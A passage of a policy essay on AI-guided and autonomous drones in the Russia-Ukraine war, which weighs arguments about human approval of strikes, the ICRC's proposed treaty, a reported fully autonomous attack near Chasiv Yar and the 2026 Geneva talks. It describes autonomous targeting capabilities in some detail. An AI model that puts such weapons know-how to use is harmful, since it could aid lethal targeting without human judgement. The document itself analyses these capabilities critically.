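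Beskrestnov is one expert, and as an adviser who wants his government to act, he has some reason to stress the danger. But he does cite a specific case, Russia's use of V2Us against petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026. He explains that an operator can give such a drone an image of a warehouse, send it in a certain direction and have it attack the first warehouse it finds. A drone that can do this is an autonomous weapon by the usual definition. Still, a petrol station is large, distinctive and fixed, so hitting one does not show that the drone could find a tank under a net.

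Others doubt that either side has got that far. Stepanenko told Euromaidan Press in 2026 that "the automatic decision-making component is still missing" and that Russian operators still had to determine the target before the drone pursued it. Ukrainian developers said much the same about their own systems, although Lrytas' *Turning point in warfare* (2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone maker has described a test attack by fully autonomous drones. The disagreement about the V2U may be about how many fly without a pilot's guidance, which is hard for outsiders to count.

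Machine vision has spread a good deal on Ukraine's side since Goncharuk called its impact minimal. ZN.ua's *Over 70 systems with AI* reported in August 2026 that the armed forces were using more than 70 AI systems. ForUA's *AI has begun to control drones on the battlefield* (2026) says soldiers could order 46 AI products for drones from the state's online marketplace, and the Defence Ministry wants machine vision on every drone at the front. Ukraine says AI-assisted strikes increased tenfold in 2026, according to InternetUA's *Artificial intelligence is changing modern war* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The increase is hard to interpret without a starting number. If AI had guided one strike in 200 before, in line with the purchases of 2024, a tenfold rise would bring the share to one in 20.

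Reports from the units are more informative. In October 2026, NPR found dozens of units using The Fourth Law's Lupynis, an autonomous drone whose software takes over for the last 500 metres. In a test NPR's reporter watched, the pilot selected a car moving along a dirt road and let go of the controls, and the drone flew itself to the car. A year earlier, moving vehicles had been the standard example of failure. But the company chose the place and the car, the drone carried no explosive, and NPR does not mention any jamming. *Found it, hit it*, a Radio Svoboda report (Kuzakov and Martyshchenko, 2026), quotes a speaker who says that the AI can see a target from a kilometre away when the pilot may not see it at all. Earlier that year, an officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces had told Euromaidan Press almost the opposite, that in battlefield tests AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets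 that sharp-eyed pilots could spot.

Goncharuk's remarks of September 2025 have therefore held up only in part. His comparison with fibre-optic cable was right at the time, and his expectation that Russia would pull ahead agrees with Beskrestnov's account, though Russia's lead seems to come more from mass production than from better engineers. But "minimal" now looks too low for Ukraine, because dozens of units would probably not keep using an AI-guided drone that didn't help them, and the ministry would be unlikely to aim for machine vision on every front-line drone if the results were as poor as in 2024.

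The older forecast was wrong about 2025, when both armies were buying fibre-optic cable to control their drones. Whether it is right about 2026 depends on what counts as an autonomous robot. Drones that steer themselves to a target chosen by a person are now common on both sides, and if they count, Goncharuk's forecast was about a year early. If the drone must also choose the target, the V2U is the strongest candidate, but nobody outside the Russian armed forces has shown that it does so on a massive scale.

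## Human control, law and the lessons for other countries

Goncharuk doubts that an army at war can keep a human in the loop. In the 2024 chapter he grants that people who want a person to approve each use of force have "noble intentions", but he argues that the principle is hard to apply on the battlefield because operators have little time, the radio link is costly and fragile, and it is difficult to check afterwards who was in control.

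### Three arguments against human approval

Goncharuk writes that in practice only two to five seconds pass between identifying a target and engaging it. That is hardly enough time for a balanced decision, so human approval may become a "formality" that only makes the attack harder to carry out. He gives no source for the figure and does not say which weapons it applies to.

It does not fit most AI-guided drones at the front, because their pilots decide earlier. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* notes that with last-mile targeting, the pilot selects the target while the video link still works. In the test that NPR watched, the software took over for the last 500 metres, which a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers in 18 seconds. The pilot could have studied the target, a car, for much longer before that. Like a gunner who has fired a shell, the pilot can't stop the attack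 if a civilian walks up to the car after the link is lost.

The figure fits interceptors better. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* describes Octopus, a Ukrainian drone designed to destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. In a mass attack, waiting for approval could lead to more deaths than it prevents. But the targets are unmanned, and American policy already permits supervised autonomy for this kind of defence. An exception for interceptors would address much of Goncharuk's concern about time, and armies could still require approval for attacks on people.

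Approval can also become a formality when there are too many targets. Ukraine's Avengers system can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or one every 50 seconds, and The Cipher Brief warns that exhausted analysts may "rubber-stamp" what it finds. In UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (2026), Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, calls the human in the loop "a nonsensical argument" because operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the machine.

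This is a more serious problem than the five seconds, but an army can measure it. The Cipher Brief recommends limiting how many alerts each person receives, auditing how often people overrule the software, and treating approval rates near 100 per cent under heavy load as a warning. Ukraine may struggle to act on such a warning because it has few people to spare to check targets more slowly.

The second argument is that remote control makes each drone more expensive and fails under jamming. However, fibre-optic drones keep a person in control until impact despite jamming, and autonomy also raises the price of each drone.

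The larger problem with remote control, which Goncharuk does not mention here, is its reliance on pilots. According to The Cipher Brief, one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a single week, and front-line units have only 50 to 60 per cent of the soldiers they should have. An army can still move pilots out of danger while leaving decisions to them. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. CSIS notes that people operated the robots remotely. Mykhailo Fedorov, the defence minister, wants operators to be able to control drones from anywhere in the country. That would require links that survive jamming, which cables provide only over short distances.

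Goncharuk's third argument is that after a mission it is hard, perhaps impossible, to establish whether a person piloted a drone or it flew by itself. He adds that the same technology works in both modes, so even a captured drone might not show which one was used. Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge, agrees that this is difficult, writing in *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that drones without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes violations easier to deny.

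They are right, but the difficulty of enforcing the rule does not show that it is wrong. Soldiers who shoot prisoners often leave no record either, and nobody concludes that the law should allow it. Goncharuk does have a fair complaint that Russia could break the rule in secret while Ukraine kept it. How much Ukraine would lose depends on whether drones that choose their own targets do better than drones whose pilots choose them, and so far there is little evidence that they do.

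### Precision and mistaken identity

Goncharuk also claims that fully autonomous systems could let a defender work more effectively and precisely than with traditional artillery. His only source is a text he wrote in 2020, two years before the full-scale invasion, so the claim is not a lesson from the war. Artillery is also the wrong comparison, because a drone with a human pilot can be more precise than artillery too. Precision would count against requiring human approval only if autonomous drones were more precise than drones whose targets a person has chosen.

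CSIS found that drones with autonomous navigation reach their targets far more often, but their precision is "not very high". Ukrainian forces expect them to strike within a reasonable radius, not to hit a particular point on the target. Choosing the right target is harder still. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the Kyiv Independent that the software can tell a tank from a human, but that nobody has solved the problem of telling a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. One reason is that most of Ukraine's footage comes from cheap analogue cameras.

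Bondar told Nover, in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that a recognition system had classified a Ukrainian soldier as a Russian one. Nobody died, but the military concluded that it could not leave such decisions to a machine. Every branch that Bondar spoke to said it did not yet trust the technology. Bondar describes human approval as a safety measure and says it has little to do with ethics, which Ukraine does not treat as a first priority.

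This is a problem for Goncharuk, who presents keeping a human in the loop as a principle that well-meaning civilians want to impose on armies. Bondar found an army that had adopted the rule itself, because weapons operating without a human in the loop might kill its own soldiers. An army with that motive can keep the rule without international inspection.

It protects civilians less well. An army has more reason to notice when its software mistakes one of its own soldiers for the enemy than when it mistakes a farmer in occupied territory for a soldier. The army's own motive will also weaken as the software improves.

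### What the Red Cross wants

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asks states for a treaty that would protect both civilians and soldiers. Its argument starts from how these weapons work. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general profile, such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle. The user therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

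The laws of war require people to distinguish military targets from civilians, to refrain from attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, and to take precautions. The ICRC concludes that a commander who activates an autonomous weapon must judge in advance whether every strike it might make would be lawful, across the whole area and period in which it is active. The ICRC considers this possible only under strict limits.

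The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose behaviour people cannot adequately predict or explain. It would allow others only where no civilians are present, with limits on what they target, where they operate and for how long. A person would have to supervise them and be able to intervene.

The ICRC's position is in some ways less strict than the principle Goncharuk argues against, since it does not ask for a person to approve every strike. An interceptor that shoots down drones over empty fields might well be acceptable. The ICRC also says that "locking on" to a target someone has already defined does not by itself make a weapon autonomous. Most of Ukraine's AI-guided drones would therefore fall outside these rules, though a drone that searches for infantry by itself would be illegal under them.

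The ICRC cites as a precedent the ban on blinding laser weapons, which states agreed to before anyone had used them widely. The comparison is encouraging, but armies probably gave up little with blinding lasers, whereas Ukraine and Russia both expect a great deal from autonomy.

### Separate rules for war

Goncharuk's blog post on Futurium is about AI law more generally. He regrets that the drafters of Ukraine's AI strategy removed material on defence, and says they should have written the document for two scenarios, "peacetime" and "wartime". They could then have kept the military provisions as a "Plan B" without weakening them to satisfy critics.

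He also argues that small and medium-sized countries should not blindly copy the laws of large ones. Smaller countries cannot afford to build state AI systems before a crisis, so activists and companies have to build them once it comes. In Ukraine many of these people ignored privacy requirements, and Goncharuk thinks the country might have fought less well if they had strictly followed the law. He wants "special regimes" for such emergencies, including rules for what happens to personal data after the war. He also asks Western countries to spend more on developing technology relative to regulating it, so that they can compete with China.

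Writing the wartime rules in advance is the best of these proposals, because a parliament can debate them calmly before a war. The rules would need an end date, though. Russia's war against Ukraine began in 2014, so such rules could have been in force there for more than a decade. The other two proposals are less developed, since Goncharuk names no system that privacy law would have stopped and gives no figures for spending on regulation or technology.

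Like Goncharuk, Ukrainian officials still argue that Ukraine needs AI to survive. In an April 2026 interview with the Associated Press, published by Sentinel Colorado, the head of the Defence Ministry's AI centre said AI was "about our survival".

Goncharuk also writes that unqualified people tried to join the work on the strategy and delayed it, mainly with arguments about ethics and human rights. Many of them declared pro-Russian positions after the invasion, and he accuses them of having been Russian agents. He names nobody and offers no evidence beyond those later positions. He says a Russian law firm offered to draft the strategy, which was a good reason to suspect that firm. But people can sympathise with Russia without working for it, and an objection about privacy may be correct whoever raises it.

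Goncharuk's complaint about regulation hardly applies to the EU AI Act, though readers of the European Commission's Futurium might think it does. Article 2 of the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company uses them. One reason, given in *Recital 24*, is that defence policy is subject to public international law. If Ukraine, which wants to join the EU, copied the Act, it would copy this exclusion too. Goncharuk may have written the post before negotiators settled the wording.

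Despite the exclusion, a company that sells the same vision software to farmers and to the army would still have to follow the Act when selling to farmers. According to an analysis on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, other laws may also still apply, and national security is hard to separate from ordinary public security. Goncharuk's complaint about privacy is stronger than his complaint about AI regulation because data protection has its own laws.

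### Four lessons for NATO and other states

Besides its advice on crowdsourcing, the chapter ends with four lessons for other countries. NATO members should follow how both Ukraine and Russia use AI and adjust their own planning and research. Governments should look for ways to keep the technology from violent non-state groups, which will also be studying the war. They should revise data and privacy rules that do not suit wartime. They should also rethink the concept of a human in the loop, because future standards for certifying weapons and verifying compliance will depend on it.

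Britain and Denmark have begun to follow the first piece of advice by training models on Ukrainian data. But Goncharuk was right to say "Ukraine and Russia", because a government that watched only Ukraine's start-ups could easily have missed how quickly Russia put AI on its cheapest drones.

Limiting the spread will be much harder, partly because of the open-source technology that Goncharuk praises. The Kyiv Independent reports that much of Ukraine's visual AI relies on open-source software, and guidance modules are cheap. However, Ukrainian manufacturers encrypt their drones' software, which CSIS says makes captured drones difficult to copy. Export controls may also help a little. China restricted sales of drone components to Ukraine, and Bondar told Nover that Ukraine responded by building its own supply chain, at a somewhat higher price and still without its own chips. An armed group would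 find it harder than a state to build such a supply chain.

Goncharuk adds a necessary limit to the lesson on data, writing that Ukraine wants to make sure nobody later uses wartime data in ways that harm human rights. Ukraine wants to develop facial recognition, among other systems, and a database of faces will still exist after the war.

The Cipher Brief proposes that an army state, for each type of mission, whether a person approves each strike, supervises the system or does neither, and explain why. Slow decisions with high stakes would need a person's approval, while defence against mass drone attacks could run under supervision. Inspectors could then test whether a weapon meets the stated level of control.

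Ukraine itself could benefit from such a scheme, since CSIS found that it had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon. UNITED24 Media reports that the Defence Ministry's current rules forbid fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets in the final stages of interception. It is not clear how Octopus fits those rules if nobody has to approve its interceptions.

In diplomacy, Ukraine sounds far more cautious than Goncharuk. Its 2025 submission to the United Nations lists the emergence of fully autonomous weapons among the risks of an arms race. It warns that people could lose control over critical military processes if they rely too much on AI, and that flawed target identification could increase civilian casualties. It also criticizes the lack of a multilateral framework to control the spread of weapons with AI, which is close to Goncharuk's second lesson. But governments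 have reasons to sound responsible at the UN. At home, according to Bondar, a white paper from the Ministry of Digital Transformation says that Ukraine aims not to limit military AI.

### The reported attack near Chasiv Yar

One reported attack would contradict Ukraine's official position. In June 2026 the magazine New Scientist published an account by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, of a test near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. Ten quadcopters cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked without anyone approving the strikes. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy told the magazine. Operators then flew other drones to the area and found that the attack had hit a couple of Russian soldiers and a truck.

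Kyiv has not confirmed the test. In August 2026 UNITED24 Media wrote that Kokhanovskyy's statements were still the only evidence that fully autonomous weapons had killed soldiers, and a drone developer may benefit from such a story. If his account is true, Ukraine used the kind of weapon the ICRC most wants to ban at about the time Goncharuk's chapter appeared.

The account supports Goncharuk on verification, since the public did not hear of the test for two years and outsiders still cannot check it. It gives little support to the claim about precision. The developers had to send other drones to find out what theirs had hit, and a drone that attacks everything it sees is safe to use only where no civilians or friendly soldiers could be.

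### The agreement in Geneva

In November 2026 the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate rules for autonomous weapons. More than 100 states had been pushing for a new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. But the convention works by consensus, so any country can block a decision.

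Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was weakened during the last night. Under the draft at about two in the morning, states were still to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Løvold also blames the United States for weakening the text, but diplomats told the Guardian that the Americans had sought a compromise while Russia stalled.

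The conference agreed on 21 November to start developing rules, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft a text (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026), but governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The Associated Press report on ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), describes the outcome as more talks without a firm commitment. Løvold expects states serious about a treaty to have to pursue it outside the convention.

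Goncharuk predicted that the war would test the power of rules when an aggressor feels free to ignore them. Russia's conduct in Geneva fits that prediction. He also expected existing rules to hamper countries that have to defend themselves, but according to Bot Mutiny, Ukraine was among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one.
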